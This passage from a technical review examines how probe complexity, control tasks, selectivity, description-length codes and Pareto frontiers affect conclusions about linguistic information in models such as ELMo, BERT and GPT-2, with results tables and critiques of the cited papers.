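| Training sentences | 39,832 | 4,000, 400 |
| Maximum training steps | 100,000 | 50,000, 25,000, 12,500, 6,000, 3,000, 1,500 |

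The last row is early stopping, which ends training before the probe fully fits its data. Linear and bilinear probes had dropout only on their inputs, while MLPs also had it after each hidden layer.

Hewitt and Liang reported accuracy on the Treebank's development set, which they also used to decide when to lower the learning rate. They published single figures without a measure of spread, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

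### Tagging: a narrow probe loses almost no accuracy

The main tagging results, in percent, are below. A few selectivity figures differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.

| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1 | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
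| MLP-1 | Dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP-1 | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2 | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP-2 | Dropout 0.4 | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| MLP-2 | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the MLP probes common at the time, which had hundreds of hidden units, were much larger than the task required.

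The caption of the paper's results table lists ten hidden units for these narrow MLPs, while the main text appears to give 45. The caption is probably right, because the paper's introduction and Hewitt's explainer, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, both attribute the improvement to ten-unit MLPs.

If so, MLP-1 with ten units and the rank-10 linear probe have the same number of weights. Their accuracies on the real tags differ by only 0.2 points, but the MLP learned 80.6 percent of the random tags and the linear probe learned 64.0 percent. The MLP's nonlinearity therefore made arbitrary labels much easier to learn but barely helped with the real tags.

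A rank-10 probe that reproduces 64 percent of a random labeling can still memorize a lot. The rank limit may also make it harder to memorize random tags than to memorize each word's real tag. Words with similar vectors often share a real tag, so a few directions can separate most nouns from most verbs, but random tags have no such pattern. The rise in selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0 shows that the probe became worse at learning arbitrary labels, but it could still have relied on word identity for the real ones.

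Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on tagging. The rationale is that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorize a vocabulary. However, part of the effect arises because a smaller training set leaves out more words, which lowers the highest possible control accuracy. Suppose that 400 sentences contain the word types of only 75 percent of the test tokens, and that guessing succeeds 15 percent of the time on the rest. Even a probe with unlimited capacity could then score at most 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 79 percent, on the random tags.

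Early stopping made little difference on tagging. Weight decay could produce a selective and accurate MLP, but only within a narrow range of values.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes made by ten linear probes and ten MLP-1 probes with default settings. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the first word could be either. The linear probes were better at recognizing singular proper nouns. In "Environmental Systems Co.", for example, the MLPs tended to tag "Systems" as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined the two, but they did not test this.

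### Dependencies: a less clear result

| Probe | Setting | Real heads | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | Default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | Dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | Weight decay 0.01 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| MLP-1 | Default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP-1 | Dropout 0.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| MLP-1 | Weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
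| MLP-2 | Default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| MLP-2 | Dropout 0.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| MLP-2 | 50 hidden units | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

Weight decay raised selectivity for both probes. In MLP-1, it cut accuracy by 8.7 points on the random rules but by only 1.8 points on the real heads. In the bilinear probe, it slightly increased accuracy on the random rules but increased accuracy on the real heads more. The default bilinear probe had probably been overfitting, and weight decay corrected that without making the probe memorize less.

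Training on fewer sentences sharply reduced accuracy on the real heads, so it was a poor option here. Early stopping made the MLPs more selective, though it had done little for tagging.

The text of Hewitt and Liang's paper contradicts these figures in places. It gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in the table that is the figure for the probe with dropout, and the default has 6.6. The table is more likely to be correct, since the paper's comparison of ELMo's layers reports 6.7 for the same default probe. The text also says that the hand-picked settings beat dropout "in all cases", but for the bilinear probe dropout reached 16.7 and the chosen weight decay only 7.9. The text lists weight decay of 0.1 as the chosen setting for both MLPs, while the caption lists it for MLP-1 and a size of 50 for MLP-2.

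Correcting the 16.7 figure weakens one of the paper's arguments. With default settings, the bilinear probe was only 4.7 points more selective than MLP-2, and MLP-2 was 4.9 points more accurate.

Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLPs remain the most accurate probes for dependencies even after tuning for selectivity, and that a bilinear function therefore misses some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. The tuned MLP-2 was more accurate than the tuned bilinear probe, at 92.8 percent against 91.0, but the tuned MLP-1 scored only 90.5. The tuned MLP-2 also learned 89.8 percent of the random rules, so its 1.8-point lead is weak evidence that the bilinear probe misses information in ELMo.

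### Why dropout did not make MLPs selective

Dropout was the most popular way to regularize probes in 2019. On tagging, no dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.8 consistently made the MLPs selective. At 0.4, accuracy rose slightly on both real and random tags. On dependencies, a rate of 0.6 helped MLP-2 but not MLP-1. Dropout helped the simpler probes, lowering the linear probe's accuracy on random tags by 3.9 points and the bilinear probe's accuracy on random rules by 8.7 points.

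The failure on MLPs has at least two plausible reasons, though the sweep does not show which is correct. One is that a probe with 1,000 hidden units can keep several copies of whatever it uses to recognize a word, so it loses little when dropout removes some of them.

The other reason is that memorizing a word's random tag takes some generalization. The test sentences contain new occurrences of words from the training sentences, each with a somewhat different vector. To score well, the probe has to learn what all the occurrences of "dog" have in common. Dropout discourages the probe from fitting the details of particular occurrences, which could make it better at recognizing the word. The rise in accuracy on random tags fits this explanation, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

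Training ten-unit MLPs with dropout would help separate the two, because those probes have little room for copies. Hewitt and Liang varied dropout only at the default width.

Hewitt and Liang's result seems to conflict with *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which found that well-tuned regularization, such as dropout, could make networks fit noise less well without harming their performance on real data. But that paper measured how well the networks fitted the noise they were trained on. When every example has its own random label, a network has to memorize the examples one by one, and dropout interferes with that. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives all occurrences of a word the same label and tests the probe on new occurrences. Dropout could plausibly make it harder to memorize individual examples without making it harder to memorize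 one label per word.

Dropout does not reliably prevent memorization, even when labels are randomized example by example. *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that image classifiers with a dropout rate of 0.5 on their fully connected layers could still fit random labels. The paper's own method, a form of dropout that removes most of a network's weights, seemed to discourage memorization more. But a network trained with it could still fit the random labels if it started from weights that already fitted them, as expected of a soft bias.

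### A larger sweep on multilingual BERT

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, trained taggers on multilingual BERT. They tried more than 10,000 combinations of settings on English, French and Spanish text, and averaged the results for each over four random seeds. They used 15 to 17 tags, assigned by the automatic tagger spaCy instead of human annotators.

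Their results support some of Hewitt and Liang's advice. Small weight decay values, such as 0.01, worked better than larger ones, and smaller probes were usually more selective. Stopping before about 24,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data, could make the probes worse, and training for much longer helped little.

Without weight decay, however, MLPs with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units had higher selectivity than simpler probes, including linear ones. Hewitt and Liang had found linear probes to be the most selective on ELMo by a wide margin. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies used different language models and numbers of tags, and Zhu and Rudzicz drew random labels uniformly while Hewitt and Liang drew them by tag frequency. Still, neither a linear probe nor a ten-unit MLP is the most selective choice for every model.

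Zhu and Rudzicz mainly wanted to compare selectivity with another way of selecting a probe, which Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020. This second method keeps the real labels and randomizes the activations instead. Its score, called the gain, is how much the probe's loss rises with the randomized activations.

The argument that the two are equivalent begins with the probe's cross-entropy loss, a measure of error that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. For labels *T* and activations *R*,

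loss = H(*T*) − I(*T*; *R*) + KL(*p* ‖ *q*).

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the labels before seeing the activations, and I(*T*; *R*) is how much the activations reduce that uncertainty. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) is the gap between the probe's predictions *q* and the best possible predictions *p*. Both selection methods subtract the real loss from a control loss. If the randomization removes all connection between labels and activations, each difference equals, up to a constant, I(*T*; *R*) plus the control probe's gap minus the real probe's gap. Neither gap can be computed, because *p* is unknown.

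The condition about randomization fails for labels that Hewitt and Liang's method assigns to word types. Once "dog" has its random tag, activations that reveal the word also reveal the tag. This is why a linear probe on ELMo could predict 71.2 percent of the random tags in new sentences. The argument works for labels shuffled separately for each example.

Zhu and Rudzicz say that the two methods agree closely in practice, but their correlations do not support this. They ranked all the probes by each method and computed the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

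| Language | Selectivity and gain | Selectivity, by accuracy and by loss | Gain, by accuracy and by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They call the agreement high because the first column is about as large as the other two, which they treat as very strong baselines, but all three are close to zero. A correlation of 0.16 means that one ranking accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance in the other. The second column may be the most worrying for anyone choosing a probe, because it shows that computing selectivity from loss instead of accuracy changes the ranking almost completely.

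The table also omits the comparison that the theory addresses, between selectivity and gain when both are measured with loss. The broad trends support the claim of agreement better than the table does, since the two methods led to similar advice about weight decay, training time and size.

### Shuffled labels do not measure capacity

Some recent studies cite Hewitt and Liang but shuffle labels across examples, which tests something different. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their probes estimated how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. On the first layer of the model's language component, they compared a linear probe with MLPs of up to 1,024 hidden units, training each on real labels and separately on labels shuffled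 across all examples.

Even the widest probes did much better on the real labels than on shuffled ones. This shows that the activations predict progress, and Bhardwaj and colleagues also take it as evidence that the layer meaningfully represents task progress. But probes of every width fail on held-out shuffled labels, so we can infer little from the large gap about whether the wide probes could take a shortcut.

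The same study gives an example of a shortcut that shuffling would not reveal. A linear probe on this layer explained 95 percent of the variance in progress. When the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, the robot's recorded movements no longer served the task, but the probe's estimates hardly changed, probably because it relied on the images alone.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on networks that track a running state, such as whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. The control kept each sequence of labels intact but assigned it to a different input sequence. Over ten shuffles and three trained networks, average control accuracy on the odd-or-even task stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, against a baseline of 50. Selectivity was therefore just accuracy minus a constant and could not distinguish a restricted probe from a flexible one.

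Shuffling labels is more useful when it preserves the shortcut a probe is suspected of using. The hidden-state probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* could score well by detecting position alone, so one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn how often each position succeeds. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1). The probes must therefore have picked up more than position.

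A similar control for tagging would shuffle the real tags among occurrences of the same word. The control probe could still learn that "back" is most often an adverb, for example, but not when it is a verb. Its best score would be close to the 92 percent that a lookup table achieves, and the gap between that score and the real probe's would measure how much the real probe uses context. Hewitt and Liang's random tags measure how easily a probe can learn arbitrary facts about words, so they are a better test of capacity but reveal less about what the real probe relied on.

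### When two controls disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed in *Probing via Prompting* that accuracy on a control task depends heavily on the activations, not only on the probe. Researchers often attribute it to the probe alone, since no language model could have learned the random labels.

They compared three ways of extracting part-of-speech tags from GPT-2. Two were probes, one linear and one an MLP with 512 hidden units in each layer. The third trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that prompted GPT-2 itself to output the tag, without a separate classifier. They tested each method on real and random tags, then repeated both tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

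| Method | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Selectivity | Random-weight copy, real tags | Random-weight copy, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting was the worst method by selectivity, because it learned more of the random tags than any other method. It looked like the best method on the random-weight copy, because it learned almost nothing there. Always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.58 percent on the real tags.

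The second test does not show that prompting learns little about the task on its own. It replaces GPT-2's weights with random ones, and because prompting has to work through the whole of GPT-2, this breaks the method too. On the trained model, the same method learned 74 percent of an arbitrary labeling. Li and colleagues nevertheless favour the second test and conclude that prompting learns little on its own. They acknowledge that the prefix has trainable parameters and could learn part of the task, but suggest that noise in a random network may stop it from doing so.

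Their criticism of the control task is stronger. All three methods learned fewer random tags from the random-weight copy than from the trained GPT-2, and the linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.75 to 35.76 percent although the probe had not changed. Training had apparently made word identity, or something close to it, easier to extract from GPT-2's activations. Accuracy on random labels therefore depends on both the probe and the activations. This complicates any comparison of selectivity across models, but it doesn't undermine Hewitt and Liang's sweep, in which every probe used the same layer.

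The two ordinary probes are also hard to compare because they had different inputs. The linear probe used only GPT-2's last layer, while the MLP used a learned mixture of all 12. The MLP's higher accuracy on random tags may come partly from easier access to word identity in the earlier layers.

### Negative selectivity

Selectivity also depends on how hard the random task is compared with the real one. In Hewitt and Liang's dependency experiment, the default MLP-1 scored 0.7 points higher on the random rules than on the real heads. To follow a rule, the probe only had to recognize a word and choose among three positions, whereas finding a grammatical head requires information about the rest of the sentence. Selectivity values for tagging and dependencies are therefore not directly comparable.

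Wang and colleagues found the same problem in their linear probes on the Pythia models, where selectivity for two grammatical properties was negative throughout training. They recommend caution in interpreting results for such tasks.

Subtracting the control scores made little difference to their main finding, which concerns timing. They compared the moment when each property's decodability rose fastest with the moment of an early peak in a separate measure, based on how the training loss responds to changes in the activations. Using the probes' raw scores instead of selectivity changed the order of these two events in only two of 24 cases (12 properties in each of two models). In both cases, one scoring method gave a clear order and the other gave a tie. The control probes' scores hardly changed during training, so subtracting them shifted many of the curves by a nearly constant amount.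 The subtraction matters more when word identity is much easier to read from one set of activations than from another, which can happen when researchers compare layers.

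## Comparing layers and models across a range of probe complexity

Researchers often use probes to find out which layer of a network, or which of several networks, encodes a concept best. Hewitt and Liang showed that the layer or network with the highest probe accuracy may not have the highest selectivity. They compared ELMo's two contextual layers with a baseline that passes ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network with random weights. The table gives accuracy on the real task in percent, with selectivity in brackets, for probes with default settings.

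| Task and probe | Untrained network | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.2 (26.0) | 96.6 (31.4) |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.1 (1.6) | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.0 (8.8) |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 79.9 (−4.3) | 89.7 (6.7) | 84.5 (6.2) |
| Dependencies, MLP-1 | 86.5 (−9.0) | 92.5 (−1.0) | 89.5 (1.4) |

With either probe, tagging accuracy is higher on layer 1 and selectivity is higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word embeddings, and that probes may use it as a shortcut to the real tags. The results support the first claim, since the linear probe learned 71.2 percent of the random tags from layer 1 but 65.2 percent from layer 2. They do not show that the layer-1 probe used the shortcut, because selectivity can be low even when a probe relies only on grammatical category.

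Selectivity is more useful for comparing ELMo's layer 2 with the untrained network. Their part-of-speech accuracies are nearly equal, but the linear probe learned 75.7 percent of the random tags from the untrained network, 10.5 points more than from layer 2. Word identity was harder to read from layer 2, so the probe probably reached the same accuracy there by using something that ELMo had learned.

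On dependencies, layer 1 is more accurate with both probes. Layer 2 is more selective with the MLP, by 2.4 points, but layer 1 is more selective with the bilinear probe, by 6.7 to 6.2. This differs from the paper's text, which describes layer 2 as more selective with every probe. The bilinear gap is too small to mean much, since the paper gives both 89.0 and 89.7 percent for the same default probe on the same layer.

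### Shrinking the training set

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, distinguished trained from untrained networks by giving the probe fewer examples. They trained recurrent networks on several tasks, including language modelling, translation and autoencoding (reproducing the input sentence), and left one network untrained. The probe was always an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. It learned part-of-speech tags from all the training sentences, 10 percent of them, or 1 percent (about 400 sentences).

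The table shows tagging accuracy on each network's first recurrent layer. The language model processed text in both directions, and both trained networks learned from 63 million sentences.

| Activations | All sentences | 10 percent | 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Autoencoder (with attention) | 91.8 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Untrained network | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
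| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |

When probes were trained on all the training data, the untrained network beat the autoencoder and came within three points of the language model. With 1 percent of the data, the untrained network fell below the autoencoder and 20 points behind the language model. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with enough examples can memorize combinations of neighbouring words along with their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activations, and the untrained network did better than every trained one.

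They also write that autoencoders overtook the untrained network at 10 percent. Their tables show this for most autoencoders on a harder task with 1,327 labels, but on part-of-speech tagging the untrained network still did slightly better than every autoencoder.

The best layer also varied with the amount of data. In the untrained network, the first recurrent layer scored higher than the word embeddings with all the data (93.7 to 90.2) but lower with 1 percent of it (74.5 to 79.1). On the harder task, a translation network's second layer scored higher than its first with all the data (92.2 to 91.6) but lower with 1 percent (77.3 to 81.2).

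Training a probe on fewer examples limits what it can memorize without reducing its capacity. It also favours activations from which a probe learns quickly, and some of the advantage of these activations has little to do with context. With 1 percent of the data, a probe on the language model's word embeddings alone scored 89.7 percent, 10.6 points more than one on the untrained embeddings. Trained embeddings probably give similar words similar vectors, which helps the probe tag words missing from its small training set.

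### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A researcher can vary a restriction and compare representations over the whole range instead of fixing it at one setting. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues argue for this because accuracy and simplicity can each mislead when used alone. Maximizing accuracy favors ever more powerful probes, and since BERT's vectors contain no more information about grammar than the sentence itself, searching for the best probe becomes ordinary tagging research. Maximizing simplicity favors the representation that gives a minimal probe the single most useful fact, which for tagging is the identity of the word.

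Their alternative is to train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. One representation dominates another if it gives higher accuracy at every level of complexity.

Pimentel and colleagues summarize a frontier as one number, its hypervolume, which here is the area under the curve divided by the maximum complexity. Suppose a representation's best accuracy is 0.6 up to a complexity of 100 and 0.9 from there to 400. Its hypervolume is (100 × 0.6 + 300 × 0.9)/400 = 0.825, which is higher than that of a representation that scores 0.8 throughout. If the researcher stops at a complexity of 200, the first representation's hypervolume drops to 0.75 and the second ranks higher. The nuclear norm has no natural maximum, so Pimentel and colleagues had to choose one, and they advise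 publishing the curves along with the hypervolumes.

They tested part-of-speech tagging and arc labelling, in which the probe receives two grammatically linked words and predicts the relation between them. The data covered Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each language, task and representation, they trained 100 linear probes, half with a nuclear-norm penalty and half with a limit on rank. They also trained 50 MLPs with zero to five hidden layers, up to 1,024 units per layer and dropout rates up to 0.5.

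Pimentel and colleagues needed a different measure of complexity for the MLPs, so they shuffled the labels example by example and measured how many the probe could fit in its training set. This shows how much a probe can memorize, which held-out accuracy on shuffled labels does not.

The table compares the tagging hypervolumes of multilingual BERT with those of two representations that ignore context. FastText gives each word a fixed vector built partly from its character sequences. A one-hot vector encodes only the word's identity.

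| Complexity measure | Vectors | English | Basque | Finnish | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | BERT | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Nuclear norm | fastText | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Nuclear norm | One-hot | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Rank | BERT | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Rank | fastText | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
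| Rank | One-hot | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Fit to shuffled labels | BERT | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fit to shuffled labels | fastText | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Fit to shuffled labels | One-hot | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Pimentel and colleagues report that fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every nuclear norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. This must mean that at least one of the two beats BERT at each norm, because one-hot vectors have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in all three languages and so cannot be ahead at every norm. One-hot vectors lead when the norm is very small, and fastText leads at larger norms. In English, one-hot vectors lead at small norms and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, leads at larger ones.

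Word identity explains much of this. A dictionary that gives each word its most frequent tag scores 72 percent in Marathi and between 83 and 87 percent in every other language. A very simple probe can do little more than assign words their usual tags, and a one-hot vector makes the word as easy to recognize as possible.

The one-hot vectors also had an advantage that the nuclear norm does not measure. Pimentel and colleagues kept the other representations fixed but trained the one-hot vectors together with the probe. Training could therefore move the nouns close together, or lengthen all the vectors so that the probe needed smaller weights. Their formula penalizes only the probe's matrix, so training could make tagging easier by changing the vectors without adding to the penalty.

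The result for fastText also depends on the measure. With rank in place of the nuclear norm, BERT overtakes fastText in Basque and Finnish, although the paper describes the two sets of results as similar. Differences in vector scale may be responsible, since they affect the nuclear norm but not the rank. fastText stays ahead on all three measures only in Turkish.

### Parsing instead of tagging

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that tagging and arc labelling are too easy for comparing representations. In their MLP experiments, probes that could memorize little were about as accurate as those that could memorize a lot. They therefore switched to full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to choose each word's head from the whole sentence. Two MLPs transform the vectors, one for possible heads and one for dependents, and a matrix of weights scores each pair. The vectors are the probe's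 only source of context.

These are the parsing hypervolumes, with complexity again measured by the fit to shuffled labels:

| Vectors | English | Basque | Finnish | Turkish | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| fastText | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Random vector for each word | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| One-hot | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

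On parsing, BERT clearly leads fastText in four languages. In English, the gap is 0.17, versus 0.04 for tagging on the same measure, and fastText barely beats random vectors. In Turkish, BERT leads on parsing even though fastText leads on tagging. Marathi is the exception, with fastText ahead 0.27 to 0.25, and the paper does not explain why.

The problem with very simple probes remains in parsing, the harder task. When Pimentel and colleagues parsed with linear transformations and measured complexity by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors again did best under the tightest restrictions.

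Easy tasks can also make context-free vectors look good in newer models. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe for the concept of ambition scored 87 percent on the averaged word embeddings of Llama-3-8B, before any of the model's layers had processed the text. This worked for passages of a few sentences but not for longer ones.

### How many directions syntax needs

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, varied rank on a parsing task and found no such reversal. Their structural probe predicts how many steps separate two words in the dependency tree. It multiplies the difference between their activation vectors by a matrix *B* and takes the squared length,

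‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖².

Training adjusts *B* so that these values match the true distances. The predicted tree is the one that links all the words in a sentence with the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the share of true links that this tree recovers, ignoring direction.

With no limit on rank, the scores were 77.0 percent for ELMo's first layer, 79.8 for layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5 for layer 15 of BERT-large. An untrained network scored 59.8, and linking each word to the next scored 48.9. The 17-point gap between ELMo and the untrained network is much wider than the 0.9-point gap for a linear tagger.

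Hewitt and Manning then limited *B* to *k* rows, so its rank was at most *k*. Raising *k* above 64 or 128 did not improve results further, though the layers had 768 or 1,024 dimensions. All three models seemed to need about the same rank, and BERT outperformed ELMo throughout.

Pimentel and colleagues object that this sweep left out one-hot vectors. The omission probably matters less here than it would for tagging. Probes on ELMo's context-free word embeddings recovered only 26.8 percent of the links, because those embeddings carry no information about a word's position in the sentence.

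In Hernandez and Andreas (2021), *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, a rank limit changes which layer looks best. Their probe projects the activations onto *d* dimensions and passes the result to a full-sized MLP, which limits the number of directions the probe can use without restricting how it uses them. For each layer, they looked for the smallest *d* that gave accuracy within five points of the layer's best.

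On tagging, BERT's word embeddings reached 81 percent accuracy with four dimensions, layer 8 reached 88 percent with seven, and layer 12 reached 85 percent with ten. The embeddings needed the fewest dimensions and the middle layers were the most accurate, but each layer had a different accuracy target, so comparing dimension counts favours layers with a low maximum accuracy. Layer 8 might also have reached 81 percent with four dimensions, and the embeddings might never reach 88 percent with any number.

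### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and complexity in a single quantity measured in bits. In its setup, a sender has to transmit all the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs. A label takes one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 1/2, and four bits if the probability is 1/16. The receiver also needs the probe, and there are two ways to account for that.

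The variational code adds the length of a description of the probe's weights. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution over weights, and training produces a second distribution that reflects how precisely each weight has to be set. The description's length is the divergence between the two, so a weight whose exact value hardly matters adds little. Training with this length in the objective also removes unneeded units. Probes on ELMo's first layer started with 1,000 units in each of two hidden layers. The probe for real tags kept 55 and 35, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260.

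In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in portions and never transmits the probe's weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until all the labels have been sent. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code, so this method includes the effect that Zhang and Bowman obtained by shrinking the training set.

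Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo with the two-layer MLP from Hewitt and Liang. Each cell below gives the figure for the real tags, then the figure for the random ones.

| Layer | Accuracy, percent | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

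Both codes are shortest for layer 1, whereas selectivity is highest for layer 2. The measures disagree because selectivity subtracts the control result, not because the codes are measured in bits. The variational code is 385 kilobits longer for the random tags than for the real ones on layer 1 and 509 kilobits longer on layer 2, so selectivity computed from code length would also be higher for layer 2.

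Description length separates the layers more reliably than accuracy does. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 versus 97.31 percent) but less accurate with another (97.38 versus 97.48 percent). The code lengths kept the same order across five seeds. They were also stable across ten MLPs with one or two hidden layers and widths from 50 to 1,000, although none of these was a linear probe.

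On other tasks, the two codes sometimes rank the layers differently. Voita and Titov state that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks in a second experiment. The variational code is indeed longer for layer 2 on all seven, but the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 on named entity recognition (26 kilobits to 27) and relation classification (8.6 to 8.8). Accuracy is also higher for layer 2 on both of these tasks.

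The discrepancy is larger for coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The variational code for ELMo's second layer was 56.8 kilobits, longer than the 54.3 kilobits for a copy with random weights. The online code was shorter for the trained layer, at 55 kilobits against 65 for the random copy, and the trained layer was also more accurate.

Pimentel and colleagues raise the more general objection that the result depends on the prior, since a researcher can always choose one that gives a favoured probe a short description. Description length removes the need to pick a single probe size, but the choice of prior still determines what counts as simple.

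### Bayesian evidence and a separate probe for each model

In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) choose the family of probes with the highest Bayesian evidence for each representation. The evidence is the probability that a family assigns to the observed labels before training, averaged over the prior distribution of the probe's weights.

This average penalizes both rigid and overly flexible families. Suppose one family can produce eight labelings and another 1,000, with equal probability within each family, and both can produce the correct one. The first gives the correct labeling a probability of 1/8 and the second 1/1,000, so the first has higher evidence. If the first family could not produce the correct labeling, its evidence would be zero. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a description length, and the length of Voita and Titov's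 variational code is an upper bound on it.

Immer and colleagues considered linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units, and tuned the weight decay separately for each representation. This tuning largely removes the effect of differences in activation scale. They ran 28 tasks, including tagging in six languages.

Random vectors never did better than trained ones. BERT did best on arc labelling in every language and on grammatical case in every language except Turkish, while fastText did best on verb tense. FastText did better than BERT on all the Turkish single-word tasks, which agrees with the tagging results in *Pareto Probing*. Immer and colleagues point out that Turkish builds words from strings of meaningful parts, and fastText's vectors reflect such parts.

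For the trained vectors, an MLP was usually the best probe on tasks involving single words and word pairs. On two tasks that required understanding whole passages, a linear probe was best for every representation, but the evidence for the trained vectors was hardly higher than for random vectors. Those probes may have done little more than predict the most common answer.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) instead calls a single fixed probe the stricter control. It compares video encoders using identical probes with about 15.9 million parameters, so that no encoder scores higher because its probe was larger or better matched to it. This rules out differences in probe size, but the resulting ranking of encoders may hold only for probes of that kind.

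A fixed setting may restrict some models' probes more than others. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of models for retinal images, uses logistic regression with the same weight decay for every encoder and does not standardize the activations, so probes on encoders with smaller activations are restricted more. The paper acknowledges that other settings could change the results of close comparisons.

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked 15 image encoders on one set of blood-cell images and compared this ranking with those on three other sets. Weakening the weight decay by a factor of 10,000 raised the average rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.44, so it must have changed at least one of the rankings.

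### Speech encoders that change places

The clearest reorderings come from speech models, not language models. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) compared nine speech encoders, first with probes modelled on a popular benchmark and then with a different set of probes. A rank correlation of 1 means the encoders kept the same order under both sets.

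| Task | First probe | Second probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
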